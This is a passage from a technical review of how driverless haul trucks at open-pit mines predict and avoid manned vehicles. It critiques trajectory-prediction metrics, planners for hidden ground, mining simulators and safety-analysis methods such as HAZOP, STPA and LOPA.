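Li and colleagues avoid this by correcting the shape of only one path at a time. For each recorded drive, they find the forecast path closest to the real one in distance and angle, and then minimise

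loss = −log p + α × L.

Here p is the probability that the network gave to the closest path, L is that path's average distance from the real one, and α sets the balance between the two terms. If a pickup turns right and the network gave its right-turn path a probability of 0.1, the first term is 2.3. At 0.8, it is 0.2. Training therefore raises the probability that the network gives to the right turn and moves that path closer to the pickup's actual track. It does not move the left-turn path towards the right, so the network can still predict left turns for other drivers.

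#### The recorded drives

Li and colleagues recorded the positions of pickups and mining trucks at two open-pit mines ten times a second, and drew the drivable areas from drone photographs and the mines' own maps. They then reduced the recordings to two frames a second, which left 16,104 frames. If each frame is one vehicle at one moment, this is about two and a quarter hours of driving. They used 70% of the frames for training, 15% for tuning and 15% for the final test, so the test covers roughly 20 minutes of driving.

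Some of the vehicles were driverless. Their paths are presumably easier to predict because they follow assigned routes, and a truck in a real system would not need to predict them because the control software would already have those routes. Li and colleagues do not report separate results for vehicles with human drivers.

### What the error figures measure

Three measures are standard in this field:

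- The average displacement error is the distance between the forecast and actual positions, averaged over all the time steps.
- The final displacement error is the same distance at the last step only.
- The miss rate is the share of cases in which no forecast path comes close enough to the real one. Li and colleagues do not state what distance counts as close enough.

When a method gives several paths, the two displacement errors use only the path that turned out to be best.

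| Method | Average error | Final error | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extended Kalman filter | 2.195 m | 5.485 m | not given |
| Network with one path | 1.287 m | 3.282 m | 0.614 |
| Best of two paths | 1.041 m | 2.604 m | 0.493 |
| Best of three paths | 0.904 m | 2.228 m | 0.373 |
| Best of five paths | 0.778 m | 1.865 m | 0.281 |

The network with one path is the fairest comparison with the Kalman filter because each makes a single forecast. The network's average error is 41% lower than the filter's, which suggests that the picture of the ground helps predict where drivers go.

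The further improvement with five paths is harder to interpret, because the best of five guesses will usually be closer than a single guess. If a network forecasts three paths with average errors of 4.0, 2.0 and 0.8 metres, it scores 0.8 metres even if it rated the first path most likely. If it gave the paths probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, the error weighted by probability would be about 3.3 metres, roughly four times the score. A truck cannot pick the best path in advance, because that path can be identified only after the pickup has driven it.

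Li and colleagues could have reported the error of the most likely path as well as that of the best one. They could also have given the Kalman filter five guesses, such as straight ahead and two rates of turn in each direction. Without these results, nobody can tell how much of the fall in error from 1.287 to 0.778 metres is due to better prediction.

Large errors at difficult moments are also hard to see in an average, because a vehicle on a straight road counts as much as one entering a junction. The Kalman filter's average final error of 5.5 metres is far below the 26 metres in the example of a pickup starting a turn, so most of the test frames were probably much easier than that. For a haul truck about 7 metres wide, a typical error of 2 metres would often be good enough. The miss rate is more worrying, because in 28% of cases none of the five predicted paths came close enough.

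### Weaknesses of the test

Li and colleagues do not state whether they separated the training and test data by mine, by vehicle or by drive. Each example covers 2.5 seconds of the past and six seconds of the future, so two examples half a second apart share eight of their 8.5 seconds. If they assigned frames at random, about 91% of the test frames would have at least one immediate neighbour in the training data, and the network could do well partly by memorising the drive. Putting each drive entirely in either the training or the test data would prevent this. Training at one mine and testing at the other would be better still, because it would show how well the network performs when a new mine buys the software or a mine rebuilds its junctions.

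In one failure shown by Li and colleagues, almost half of the predicted paths cross ground where a vehicle cannot drive. The training method makes this likely because it corrects only the closest path and includes no penalty for driving through a bank. Li and colleagues suggest deleting such paths or building knowledge of plausible ones into the network. Deleting them is easy but relies on an accurate map. If a grader had opened a track through a bank and the map still showed the bank, the software would delete the correct path for a pickup using that track.

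The picture also shows only the vehicle whose path the network predicts. Li and colleagues left out the others because the recordings contained few interactions, but in a collision the interaction matters most. A pickup driver may slow down for an approaching haul truck or speed up to get across first. Because the network has no information about the truck, it makes the same forecast for a pickup at a junction whether a 600-tonne truck is 50 metres away or the road is empty.

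The recordings do not include graders or dozers, although such machines were a far more common hazard than light vehicles at Jimblebar.

The test does not include a braking decision. A forecast that is wrong by only one metre can show a pickup stopping at the edge of a junction when it actually rolls into the truck's path. The displacement error is ten times larger for a forecast that is wrong by ten metres along an empty side road, though that mistake may make no difference. To test the decision, researchers would have to replay each encounter with a braking rule that uses the forecast, count the missed and unnecessary stops, and compare them with those of a simple safety envelope.

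### Six seconds and the time to stop

Li and colleagues aim to predict six seconds ahead. They give the number of forecast positions as six, which implies one position a second, but they sample the past every half-second. If the forecast positions were also half a second apart, they would cover only three seconds. Their published code should show which figure is correct. The comparison below assumes six seconds.

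For a truck with speed v and braking rate a, the earlier braking arithmetic means the forecast has to reach at least v / 2a seconds ahead, plus any delay before the brakes take hold. If the truck carries on, the junction also has to stay clear until the truck is through. *Conflict Resolution of Connected Trucks at Intersection in Open-Pit Mine* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2023) simulates trucks 11 metres long on roads 27 metres wide, so a truck travels 38 metres between entering a junction and clearing it.

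The table uses these dimensions and a delay of two seconds. The speeds are the limits for main haul roads and intersections that Zhao and colleagues take from a Chinese design standard. The rate of 3.9 m/s² is the most that tyre grip allows at the lower end of their friction range for gravel roads.

| Condition | Braking rate | Forecast needed to stop in time | Forecast needed to clear the junction |
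|---|---|---|---|
| 40 km/h, level | 1.5 m/s² | 5.7 s | 9.1 s |
| 40 km/h, level, braking at the limit of grip | 3.9 m/s² | 3.4 s | 6.8 s |
| 40 km/h, down a 10% slope | 0.5 m/s² | 13.1 s | 16.5 s |
| 20 km/h, level | 1.5 m/s² | 3.9 s | 10.7 s |
| 20 km/h, down a 10% slope | 0.5 m/s² | 7.6 s | 14.4 s |

A six-second forecast is just long enough for a truck at 40 km/h on level ground to stop for a pickup that will be in the junction when the truck would arrive. It is too short on a descent. It is also too short, in every row of the table, to establish that the junction will stay clear while the truck crosses. Driving more slowly doesn't solve this, because a slower truck takes longer to cross. A forecast could therefore justify an extra stop more easily than it could justify cancelling one.

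A right-of-way rule makes the task easier, since the software only has to determine whether the pickup will stop. But the pickup's motion may not show this until too late. If the pickup is travelling at 40 km/h and its driver normally brakes at 2 m/s² to give way, braking starts 31 metres from the junction, 2.8 seconds away at that speed. Until then, a pickup whose driver is about to stop can move exactly like one whose driver has not noticed the junction. The truck in the first row had to decide almost three seconds before the pickup would start braking.

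This supports the claim that a truck must act before the other vehicle's path is evident. If the two drivers' movements are identical so far, even a perfect model of those movements can only estimate how often drivers stop at that junction. Even if 99% of them stop, the truck still has to allow for the other 1%, for example by approaching slowly enough that it can still stop if the pickup doesn't start braking when it should.

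### From predicted paths to conflicts

Once software has a path for each vehicle, it has to determine whether two of them will be in the same place at the same time. Zhao and colleagues draw a circle around each truck with a radius of

½ × √(length² + width²) + safety margin.

In one study, the software draws a circle around each truck and predicts a conflict when two circles will touch. The trucks are 11 metres long and 7 metres wide, so each circle has a radius of 6.5 metres. Without a safety margin, a conflict begins when the centres are 13 metres apart. Circles make the calculation fast but include empty space at the trucks' sides. Two trucks driving down the middle of their own halves of a 27-metre-wide road pass with their centres 13.5 metres apart. A margin of just 30 centimetres per truck would turn this ordinary pass into a conflict, unless the software also took the lanes into account.

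When the system predicts a conflict, it decides which truck has priority, for example by letting a loaded truck go before an empty one, and slows the other. It also lowers speed and acceleration limits in bad weather, in dust and on poor roads. In simulation, the trucks kept the required distance. But the method controls only speed, because it assumes that every truck is connected and follows a known route. A pickup has no known route, so software would have to run the same check on each of its predicted paths and add up the probabilities of those that conflict. If paths with probabilities of 20% and 5% cross the truck's route, the chance of a conflict is 25%, provided the probabilities are accurate. Li and colleagues do not test whether their probabilities are accurate.

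Goli, Moniri-Morad and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Safety in Hauling Operations*, simulated 10,000 hours of haulage at an open-pit mine in Nevada. For each point on the road network, they calculated a "collision probability" by dividing the number of times two trucks were there together, within a tolerance of time and distance, by the total number of trucks that passed. The tolerance is long enough for two trucks to pass each other completely, so on a two-way road the calculation may well count safe passes as collisions. The results can guide the design of a mine, but the method is better for finding busy places than for estimating how often trucks will collide there.

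#### Probability fields

Bissonette and Sbai (2023), in *Evaluation of Models for Interaction Probability in Autonomous Monitor and Control Environments*, propose a method that includes the uncertainty from the start. They work at NIOSH and want driverless machines to be able to operate near people without the separate roads and exclusion zones that small mines struggle to afford. Their system would work in four stages:

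1. It extends each vehicle's path along a smooth curve, using its present speed, its acceleration and the rate at which the acceleration is changing.
2. It surrounds the future position with a probability field that grows with time. The field is long and narrow for a haul truck that keeps to its assigned track, and becomes much wider if the truck strays.
3. It finds the moment when two vehicles will pass closest to each other, and multiplies the probability of contact by the cost of the collision.
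4. It compares alternatives, such as slowing down, turning or warning the other vehicle, and recommends the one with the lowest total risk.

The approach needs little computing power, and engineers could trace why it made a particular recommendation. It still has problems. Small errors in the measured motion grow quickly along a curve of this kind. If the rate of change of acceleration is wrong by only 0.1 m/s³, the forecast position is off by 3.6 metres after six seconds. The rule for straying trucks may also be too sensitive. Bissonette and Sbai treat a truck as normal within three standard deviations of its track but widen the field beyond two. If the deviations follow a normal distribution, about one measurement in 22 would widen the field while the truck was driving normally. (Their worked example of the risk calculation also contains a slip: a probability of one in a million times a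 cost of 100,000 is 0.1, not 10.)

Bissonette and Sbai accept machine learning for recognising objects and predicting behaviour but reject it for the risk decision, because nobody can check how it will respond to circumstances missing from its training. This division is sensible but incomplete, since a transparent risk calculation will still give the wrong answer if a learned predictor supplies the wrong path. Their proposal had not yet been tested in simulation, in small-scale trials or on full-size machines. Their later paper, *Perceptive Track Projection*, adds information about what each machine is doing, such as drilling, dumping or driving, to reduce false alarms without missing real hazards. The Sydney researchers had used context for the same purpose more than a decade earlier.

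### Work from 2025 and 2026

The problem is simpler in underground mines. *Evaluation of Coordination Strategies for Underground Automated Vehicle Fleets in Mixed Traffic* (2025) concerns driverless fleets in narrow tunnels, where manually driven vehicles add unpredictability where routes overlap. It calls for coordination that responds to the human drivers' movements in real time. A tunnel leaves a driver few choices of path, so the main uncertainty is when the vehicle will arrive, whereas in an open pit, software has to estimate both the path and the timing.

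Some newer predictors handle the driver's manoeuvre separately from the exact path. In *A dual-layer network architecture for long-term trajectory prediction in unstructured scenarios*, Ma, Hua and colleagues (2026) use one network to classify the manoeuvre and a second to generate the path. This could suit mine junctions, where it is often most important to predict whether a pickup will turn at all, and a mine could check the manoeuvre classifications separately. But the method is for unstructured driving in general, and its accuracy on haul roads has yet to be shown.

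Other researchers predict when the driverless truck itself will go off course. *Prediction of driving departure of mining autonomous transport vehicles* describes a method for forecasting, one to five seconds ahead, when poor control or inaccurate steering will take a truck off its reference path. Its detection step takes 0.142 milliseconds on average, so computing time is no obstacle. An early warning could help at a mine like Jimblebar, where trucks often left their lanes. The method's performance on a wet ramp depends on how well its data represent the loss of grip.

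Zeng and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that mines are harder than cities for learned driving software. All the existing methods they tested did markedly worse on recorded mining data than on the usual city benchmarks, with larger path errors and more collisions. The best of those methods, SparseWorld, had an average error of 0.85 metres and a collision rate of 0.33%. Their own system reduced these to 0.44 metres and 0.10%.

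These errors are not comparable with those of Li and colleagues, because this system plans the truck's own path instead of forecasting another vehicle's. A low error means that the planned path is similar to the one the recorded vehicle took. The collision rate also has limited meaning in a test on recorded data, because the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements whatever the truck does. A pickup whose driver would have braked for the truck drives into it, and one whose driver would have pulled out because the truck slowed down stays where it was. Zeng and colleagues therefore also tested the system in simulation, where the truck's actions affect what happens next.

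## Planning around unseen ground: tests in simulation

Tests on recorded data cannot show whether a forecast prevents a collision, because the other vehicles in a recording cannot respond to the truck. In a closed-loop test, the software chooses an action, a simulator moves the truck and the other vehicles in response, and the software chooses its next action based on the result.

*nuTruck* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for driving software in electric trucks, identifies two more weaknesses of tests on recordings. These tests cannot give credit for a good path that differs from the recorded one. If the recorded driver passed a parked excavator on the left, a plan to pass it on the right with plenty of room counts as an error of several metres. The tests also miss errors that build up, because each new plan starts from the recorded path. Suppose the software makes two plans a second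 and steers 10 centimetres too far to the right in each. Its error stays at 10 centimetres on recordings, but on a road the truck would be 6 metres off course after 30 seconds if nothing corrected it.

In *FusionPlanner*, Teng and colleagues tested whether a simulated truck could correct such errors. The truck began each trial up to 10 degrees off its heading and up to a metre to one side, and had 20 seconds to return to its line. The best version succeeded in 90% of trials on straight roads, 71% on left turns and 61% on right turns. Teng and colleagues suspect that right turns were harder because the banks beside the road hid more of the ground from the lidar.

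### Occupied, free or unseen

Zeng and colleagues designed their planner, UnsDrive, to treat hidden ground as unknown instead of empty. It divides the space around the truck into small blocks and traces the lidar pulses through them:

- If a pulse ends in a block, the block is occupied.
- If at least one pulse passes through and none ends there, it is free.
- If no pulse reaches it, it is unseen.

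UnsDrive repeats this for several recent frames. A block's visibility is the share of those frames in which the lidar observed it as either occupied or free. The probability that the block is unknown is one minus the visibility. UnsDrive also multiplies its first, camera-based estimate of an obstacle by the visibility.

Suppose the lidar observed a block in three of the last five frames, and the cameras give a 0.1 probability of an obstacle. The visibility is 0.6, so the unseen probability is 0.4 and the obstacle probability falls to 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. The risk is then

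obstacle probability + weight × unseen probability = 0.06 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.26.

If the lidar had observed the block in all five frames, the risk would be 0.10. The weight of 0.5 is an example. Zeng and colleagues set it between 0 and 1 but do not publish the value or the number of frames.

The example uses a single block, but a truck drives over ground, so UnsDrive takes the highest obstacle probability and the highest unseen probability in each vertical column of blocks. Lidar never reaches the blocks inside the ground, so a column that included them would always count as unseen. Zeng and colleagues do not explain how they leave these blocks out. Doing so is harder on a ramp, where the surface is at a different height in each column.

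The visibility score also does not depend on which frames are missing. If dust has just covered the block, the two missing frames are the latest ones, and the older observations may be out of date. The lidar records ten frames a second, so five frames cover half a second, in which a pickup at 40 km/h travels 5.6 metres.

The score also does not depend on what is likely to be in the hidden area. A pickup is much more likely to come out from behind a stockpile at a busy junction than from behind one at a dead end, but both areas get the same risk. The score could distinguish them if it used position reports from the pickups, or forecasts for pickups that the truck detected before they went out of sight.

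### Choosing a path for the truck

UnsDrive generates several possible paths for the truck itself. It starts from random points and moves them step by step, in directions it learned from recorded drives, until they form a plausible path. Different random points can lead to different paths, for example one to the left of a parked excavator and one to the right.

Training penalizes UnsDrive for paths that enter blocked or unseen ground. The penalty is the average, over all points on a path, of the risk above a set tolerance. If three points have risks of 0.05, 0.26 and 0.60 and the tolerance is 0.10, they contribute 0, 0.16 and 0.50, so the penalty is 0.22. A path that stays on well-observed open ground has no penalty.

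When driving, UnsDrive scores each path for general quality, obstacles and unseen ground, then follows the highest-scoring one. Its error figures are therefore for a path it chose in advance, unlike the best-of-five figures for forecasts of other vehicles.

The truck may still enter unseen ground. Some tolerance is necessary because a truck that avoided all hidden ground could never drive over a crest. With a weight of 0.5, completely hidden ground has the same risk as fully visible ground with a 50% chance of an obstacle. The penalty can also make the truck slow down, because a slower path covers less distance in the same time and may end before the hidden area begins.

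However, Zeng and colleagues report results only for paths that extend three seconds ahead. At 40 km/h, that path is 33 metres long, but the truck in the earlier braking example needs 63 metres to stop on level ground with a two-second delay. The whole path can therefore be in view when the truck is already too close to stop before the hidden area beyond it. With the same braking and delay, a truck can stop within its three-second path only at speeds up to about 11 km/h.

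A simple rule would close this gap by keeping the truck slow enough to stop within the ground it can see. If the truck in the example can see 30 metres of road, the rule limits it to about 25 km/h. The limit must be lower if a pickup could drive out of the hidden area towards the truck. Zeng and colleagues compare UnsDrive with four other learned planners but not with a rule like this, so their results do not show whether a mine needs a learned planner to handle blind corners.

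### MineLoop and its simulated drivers

Zeng and colleagues built the MineLoop simulator to test UnsDrive. Its scenes come from surveys and drone maps of mines and include ramps, junctions, loading areas, dumps and temporary work zones. At each step, MineLoop produces images from six cameras and point clouds from four lidars. UnsDrive returns steering, throttle and brake commands, and a detailed physical model calculates how the truck moves. Researchers can add dust, fog, rain or darkness and shorten the lidar's range. A run ends when the truck collides, stays off the road too long, reaches its destination or runs out of time.

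The other trucks, excavators, loaders and smaller vehicles react to what happens around them as they follow, overtake, give way, queue, load and dump. Zeng and colleagues adapted this behaviour to heavy-vehicle dynamics and mining rules, but they do not report comparing it with recordings of human drivers.

Zeng and colleagues do not describe any simulated drivers who misread a display or drive straight at a truck to make it stop, as some people at real mines have done. If every simulated driver gives way correctly, a planner can do well by relying on that.

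### A low collision rate but many failed routes

Zeng and colleagues ran two kinds of test. The first used 89 recorded scenes with 34,229 frames, which would be just under an hour of driving at ten frames a second. In the second, closed-loop test, the planner drove whole routes in the simulator. MineLoop generated the recorded scenes too, so neither test contains data from a real truck.

| Planner | Average collision rate, recorded scenes | Collision rate at three seconds, recorded scenes | Routes completed, closed loop |
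|---|---|---|---|
| UnsDrive | 0.10% | 0.19% | 68.56% |
| SparseWorld | 0.33% | 0.75% | 58.27% |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.36% | 0.83% | 53.14% |
| OccWorld | 1.29% | 2.95% | 47.26% |
| OccNet | 1.51% | 3.28% | 43.69% |

The five planners rank in the same order in both tests, so the recorded scenes were useful for comparing them. But the scenes gave little idea of how well any planner would drive. UnsDrive had a collision rate of only 0.10% in the recorded scenes, yet it failed to complete nearly a third of its routes in the other test.

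Part of the explanation is that the collision rate applies to single short plans, while a route takes many. Suppose a route takes three minutes and the planner makes two plans a second, or 360 in all. If each plan had an independent 0.1% chance of ending the run, about 30% of routes would fail, which is close to UnsDrive's 31%. By the same calculation, SparseWorld would fail on 70% of routes, but it failed on only 42%. So the number of plans matters, but the collision rate in recorded scenes can't be converted directly into a rate of failed routes.

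For safety, the reason for each failure matters more than the total number of failures. A truck that waits at a junction until time runs out counts as a failure, as does one that hits a pickup. MineLoop records collisions, departures from the road and the shortest time to a collision, but Zeng and colleagues do not break the failures down by cause. They publish a driving score that combines progress with penalties, in which UnsDrive gets 84.25 and SparseWorld 77.36, but such a score can improve even when collisions increase, if progress improves enough.

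They also leave out the number of routes. A gap of ten percentage points could easily be due to chance with 100 routes per planner, but almost certainly not with 1,000.

### How much the treatment of unseen ground helped

Zeng and colleagues started with a basic version of UnsDrive and added one part at a time to find out which parts produced the improvement.

| Version | Average collision rate, recorded scenes | Routes completed, closed loop |
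|---|---|---|
| Basic planner | 0.39% | 55.12% |
| With the map of occupied, free and unseen space | 0.26% | 63.89% |
| With the penalty during training as well | 0.14% | 65.61% |
| With the scoring of paths as well | 0.10% | 68.56% |

On recorded scenes, adding the map of unseen space cut the collision rate by a third, and the training penalty cut it by almost as much. The difference between them was much larger in the closed-loop test, where the map raised the share of completed routes by 8.8 percentage points, about two-thirds of the total gain, and the penalty raised it by only 1.7 points.

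The 8.8-point gain may overstate the benefit of marking ground as unseen, because the basic planner may not have had even an ordinary map of occupied and free space. If it didn't, some of the gain comes from having any three-dimensional map. Comparing planners whose maps differ only in the unseen category would isolate the benefit of marking unseen ground.

None of these gains measures how well UnsDrive predicts human drivers. UnsDrive uses information about nearby vehicles as one of its inputs but does not produce a separate forecast for each vehicle, so a mine could not use it to estimate how likely a pickup is to turn left. Zeng and colleagues also did not test the planner without the information about other vehicles, so how much this information contributes is unknown.

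Better handling of hidden ground could reduce the need to predict other vehicles' paths. A truck that slows down before a blind junction has more time to respond to whatever comes out, including a vehicle that no predictor could have forecast. However, the truck loses time at every blind junction, and most of them will be empty.

### Earlier datasets and simulators

In *AutoMine*, Li, Li and colleagues (2022) published what they believe was the first driving dataset from open-pit mines. They recorded more than 18 hours at five mines in Inner Mongolia and Shaanxi, using an SUV and two sizes of mining truck, and labelled 90,000 objects in 18,000 frames. The labels include pedestrians and civilian vehicles, which are a small share of the traffic. They chose frames with many objects, partly by hand, so the labelled frames cannot be used to estimate how often trucks meet pickups. They left prediction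 for later work. Li, Teng and Wang (2025) have since described data from five vehicles at eight mining sites, with tests of positioning and navigation.

Teng and colleagues built the Parallel Mining Simulator to test FusionPlanner. For MineLoop, Zeng and colleagues took the scene-building method and the physical model of the truck from PMWorld, a 2023 testing platform by Ai, Liu and colleagues. A separate behaviour engine moves MineLoop's other vehicles. In *MineSim Simulator is published!*, Chen (2024) announced an open-source simulator from Beihang University that tests how trucks plan paths around obstacles. Each platform handles the people in other vehicles differently.

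| Resource | Main use | How manned vehicles appear |
|---|---|---|
| AutoMine | Detection and positioning | As labelled boxes in recordings from real mines |
| Parallel Mining Simulator | Steering and speed control | As machines that follow a program, including water trucks and dozers |
| OpenMines | Dispatch | Not as drivers who interact, since traffic only causes random delays |
| MineSim | Planning around obstacles | As replayed recordings, or as simulated drivers who react |
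| MineLoop | Planning from cameras and lidar | As simulated drivers who react and follow mining rules |

*OpenMines* does not model how drivers interact, which is reasonable because a dispatcher needs to know how long a trip will take, not who gave way. The same gap is a greater limitation in the Parallel Mining Simulator. That simulator can include water trucks and dozers, but its three standard tests measure whether a truck keeps to the road, recovers from an error and gets through junctions. None separately scores encounters with manned vehicles.

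AutoMine has the most realistic vehicles, but they cannot react. MineSim comes closest to combining real traffic with vehicles that react, because its scenarios use driving data collected at mines. One of its two scenario libraries covers mixed traffic at sloping, irregular junctions, where predicting a pickup's path should matter most. The other tests how a truck gets around stationary obstacles.

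### How MineSim's drivers react

MineSim's *Simulation engine* describes several ways to move the other vehicles. The simplest replays the recording. Another uses the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for how drivers follow the vehicle ahead:

acceleration = a × [1 − (v / v₀)⁴ − (s* / s)²], where s* = s₀ + vT + v × Δv / (2√(ab)).

Here v is the driver's speed, v₀ the preferred speed, s the gap to the vehicle ahead and s* the gap the driver wants. The wanted gap depends on a minimum distance s₀, a preferred time gap T and the closing speed Δv. Finally, a is the highest acceleration and b is a comfortable rate of braking.

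Suppose a pickup is travelling at its preferred speed of 40 km/h towards a stationary truck 60 metres ahead. With s₀ = 5 metres, T = 1.5 seconds, a = 1 m/s² and b = 2 m/s², the driver wants a gap of 65 metres and brakes at about 1.2 m/s². A more aggressive driver, with T = 0.8 seconds and b = 3 m/s², wants only 50 metres and brakes at 0.7 m/s².

Both drivers notice the truck immediately and start to brake. MineSim can make drivers conservative, moderate or aggressive by changing these values, but the aggressive setting does not make a driver distracted. To simulate the driver who was looking at a screen between the seats, researchers would have to add a period in which the formula leaves out the truck.

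At an unmarked junction, it is also unclear which vehicle is "ahead". MineSim therefore has an improved version in which each simulated driver assumes that other vehicles will keep their speed and rate of turn, and checks whether they will cross the driver's path. A fourth option moves each vehicle with the network that Li and colleagues developed to predict paths. This allows more varied movements but needs more computing power, and the vehicles sometimes behave in ways that are hard to explain.

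### An experiment that would measure prediction

MineSim lets researchers change the truck's predictor and leave the rest of the software alone. It offers three:

1. A perfect forecast reads the other vehicle's future path from the recording.
2. A simple forecast assumes constant speed and a constant rate of turn.
3. A learned forecast comes from the network by Li and colleagues.

Researchers could run the same planner through the same junctions with each of these forecasts and count collisions and unnecessary stops. The perfect forecast would give a rough upper limit on how much better prediction could help. If it prevented hardly any more collisions than the simple forecast, a better learned predictor could not help that planner much at those junctions. If it prevented many more, the results with the learned forecast would show how much of the possible benefit the network achieves.

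The limit applies only to replayed traffic, because drivers who react may leave their recorded paths and make the "perfect" forecast wrong. MineSim recommends perfect forecasts for replayed traffic and simple forecasts for traffic that reacts. Comparing these two modes would therefore mix the effect of the forecast with the effect of the drivers' reactions. A fair test with reacting traffic would keep the drivers' rules the same and change only the truck's forecast.

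Tests in simulation should also avoid using the learned predictor to drive the pickups whose paths it forecasts. If it did both, the pickups would move as it predicts, and its forecasts would look more accurate than they would in a mine.

### From simulation to real trucks

Zeng and colleagues did not test UnsDrive on a physical truck and call such tests important future work. Results in a real mine could differ greatly from those in simulation. If the simulator assumed good grip but the real road was very slippery, the truck in the earlier braking example would need 63 metres to stop instead of the simulated 41, which would turn a simulated near miss into a collision.

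A more detailed physical model helps only if its values match the truck and the road. In *Research on high-efficiency parallel simulation systems for unmanned mines*, Liu, Wen and He (2025) combined terrain mapped by drone to the centimetre with a truck model that has 16 degrees of freedom, covering the body, suspension, tyres and steering. Their reported validation covers the speed and scale of the simulation, with 45 trucks, but not how closely a simulated truck's braking matches a real truck's.

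Some tests include real equipment. dSPACE, which sells test systems, describes how the Chinese manufacturer SANY connects a dump truck's real control unit to simulated sensors and traffic. This can reveal software delays and wrong commands without moving a truck, but the brakes, tyres and road are still simulated. Teng and colleagues report in *Scenario Engineering* that they validated their approach at two open-pit mines.

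A test can also combine a real truck with a virtual pickup. *Simulation system of mine unmanned vehicle based on parallel control theory* describes a system in which vehicles at the mine interact with virtual ones. The truck could drive down a real wet ramp while its software received the virtual pickup's position. If the truck failed to stop in time, nobody would be hurt. A person at a driving simulator could control the pickup, which would add some of the hesitation and misjudgement that formulas leave out. However, that person may take more risks than a real pickup driver because they are in no danger.

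To check whether the truck's lidar can detect a real pickup in real dust, which a simulated test would not show, engineers could tow a dummy vehicle across the road at a closed-off junction, then repeat the approach in the simulator. They would compare when the truck detected the dummy, when the brakes took hold, how far the truck travelled before it stopped and whether it stayed in its lane. Differences would help them find what to correct. Comparing only the number of completed routes would be less useful, because the real and simulated totals could match by coincidence.

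Developers of road vehicles have begun to build this comparison into their test systems. *VP-AutoTest* (2025) presents a platform that mixes virtual and physical traffic and checks its results against real-world experiments. *How Simulation Helps Autonomous Driving* (2023) reviews parallel testing, in which engineers keep updating the virtual test ground with data from the real one. A mine would need to make these updates especially often, because a simulated junction may be out of date within a month, and the real road's grip may change as soon as a water cart has passed.

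## How a learned predictor could be shown to be safe

Before letting a learned predictor influence braking on its own roads, a mine operator needs more than a good score in simulation. It needs a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated place. The main claim might be that driverless trucks will hit a pickup at a particular junction less than once in 1,000 years. Supporting claims would be that the trucks detect the pickup, that the forecast covers what its driver does, and that the brakes stop the trucks in time. Writing the claims down helps the operator see which has the weakest evidence, and for a predictor this is usually the claim that the forecast covers what the driver does.

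The SUCCESS Project Team (2020), from Mälardalen University, Volvo Construction Equipment and a safety consultancy, drew safety arguments for Volvo's Electric Site as diagrams that link each claim to its evidence. The site is a Swedish quarry with eight driverless haulers, and a loader and an excavator with people in them. The team set limits on measured quantities. When a measurement went outside its limit, software identified the argument that relied on it and updated the diagram. The team's demonstration in Volvo's training simulators shows that the record-keeping works but gives little evidence about the safety of a real quarry.

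### Searching for hazards

A safety case covers only the hazards somebody has thought of, so engineers start by looking for hazards. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry, a team applies guide words such as "late", "no" and "incorrect" to each part of a system or each message it sends. Ul Muram, Javed and Punnekkat, in *System of Systems Hazard Analysis Using HAZOP and FTA*, applied HAZOP to the same quarry. For example, if a hauler receives the loader's position late, it may come too close to the loader. They then drew fault trees, which work backwards from an accident to the combinations of events that could cause it, and identified communication failure as the most vulnerable point.

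Some of their remedies are weak. For example, they recommend an efficient networking protocol for cases where a person sends a hauler on the wrong route, but the protocol would still transmit the wrong route.

The HAZOP guide words can help identify ways a path predictor might fail. There may be no forecast because a pickup has only just come out from behind a stockpile, or the forecast may arrive too late for the truck to brake. But a HAZOP does not show how often either problem occurs.

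System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from a system's commands instead of its parts. Leveson explains in *STPA Handbook* that unsafe interactions between components can cause accidents even when no component has failed. The 2014 water-cart collision fits this description, since WorkSafe Western Australia traced it partly to a junction that was in the control system but was not marked on the ground.

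Engineers using STPA first define the losses they want to prevent, then draw a diagram of who or what gives commands to whom. For each command, they ask how it could be unsafe, and finally they look for causes. Take the command to brake for a pickup:

- The truck may not brake because the forecast shows the pickup turning away.
- It may brake for a pickup that was about to stop anyway, and slide on a wet ramp.
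- It may brake too late because the forecast changes only when the pickup starts to turn.
- It may release the brakes too soon because a new forecast shows a clear road while the pickup is still rolling.

The last problem would not show up in an average displacement error, because each forecast could be off by only a metre or two.

#### What the quarry studies found

Baumgart, Fröberg and Punnekkat (2018), in *Can STPA be used for a System-of-Systems?*, tried STPA on the quarry and found it inadequate for several machines working together. Their follow-up, *A State-based Extension to STPA for Safety-Critical System-of-Systems*, examines how a person with a remote control takes over a hauler from the control system. They found 15 unsafe commands in even a simplified version of this handover. One was an unintended order to switch to remote control, which could leave the hauler moving with nobody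 controlling it.

STPA examines one command at a time, so it can miss dangerous combinations. Baumgart and colleagues also simulated the modes of each machine and the delays between them. In one run, the hauler was in autonomous and remote mode at once. That cannot happen in practice, but it led to a real problem: if an operator hands a hauler back and immediately asks for it again, the commands can cross in the network and leave the hauler in the wrong mode. The simulation becomes hard to check as machines are added, and a mine has far more than eight machines.

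Changes of mode are also a problem for other mining machines. Berger, Tiusanen and Malm, in *Assessing an automated mining operation with STPA*, studied a mechanic approaching one of three automated drill rigs. Six commands had 15 unsafe variants, which could cause a loss in over 40 ways. Many of these involved misunderstandings between the mechanic and the remote operator.

#### What drivers do around the trucks

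In *Human-system integration risk assessment for automation in mining*, Hassall, Seligmann and colleagues compared four risk assessment methods in workshops in 2021, including a workshop on surface haulage with nine people from the industry. The methods were a general hazard review, an analysis of equipment failures, STPA, and SAfER, a technique for analysing how people decide what to do, for instance by habit, guesswork or copying others. The researchers concluded that no method was enough on its own. The average effectiveness scores ranged from 3.70 to 3.96 out of 5, too close to rank the methods.

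The hazards participants described are more informative. Drivers of light vehicles steer through corners to avoid the trucks' permission lines, because a stopped truck may need someone to recover it. With practice, they do this without looking at the screen. Others assume that trucks will stay in the existing wheel tracks, although the control system can assign a different path.

A pickup driver's path can therefore depend on where the driver expects the truck to go. The network by Li and colleagues has no information about the truck or its permission line, so it could not learn this habit properly. A HAZOP of the software alone would probably not have revealed the problem, because it comes from the drivers' behaviour.

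### A layers-of-protection example

In layers of protection analysis (LOPA), engineers roughly quantify a hazard by estimating how often a dangerous event begins and multiplying that by the probability that each safeguard fails. Brosque and Halder (2024), in *A Safety Framework to Assess Autonomous Construction and Mining Equipment*, combine LOPA with STPA and a failure analysis for a haul truck at the Californian test site of their company, SafeAI. Their layers are site procedures, a remote stop and the truck's own perception, but they do not publish probabilities for these layers.

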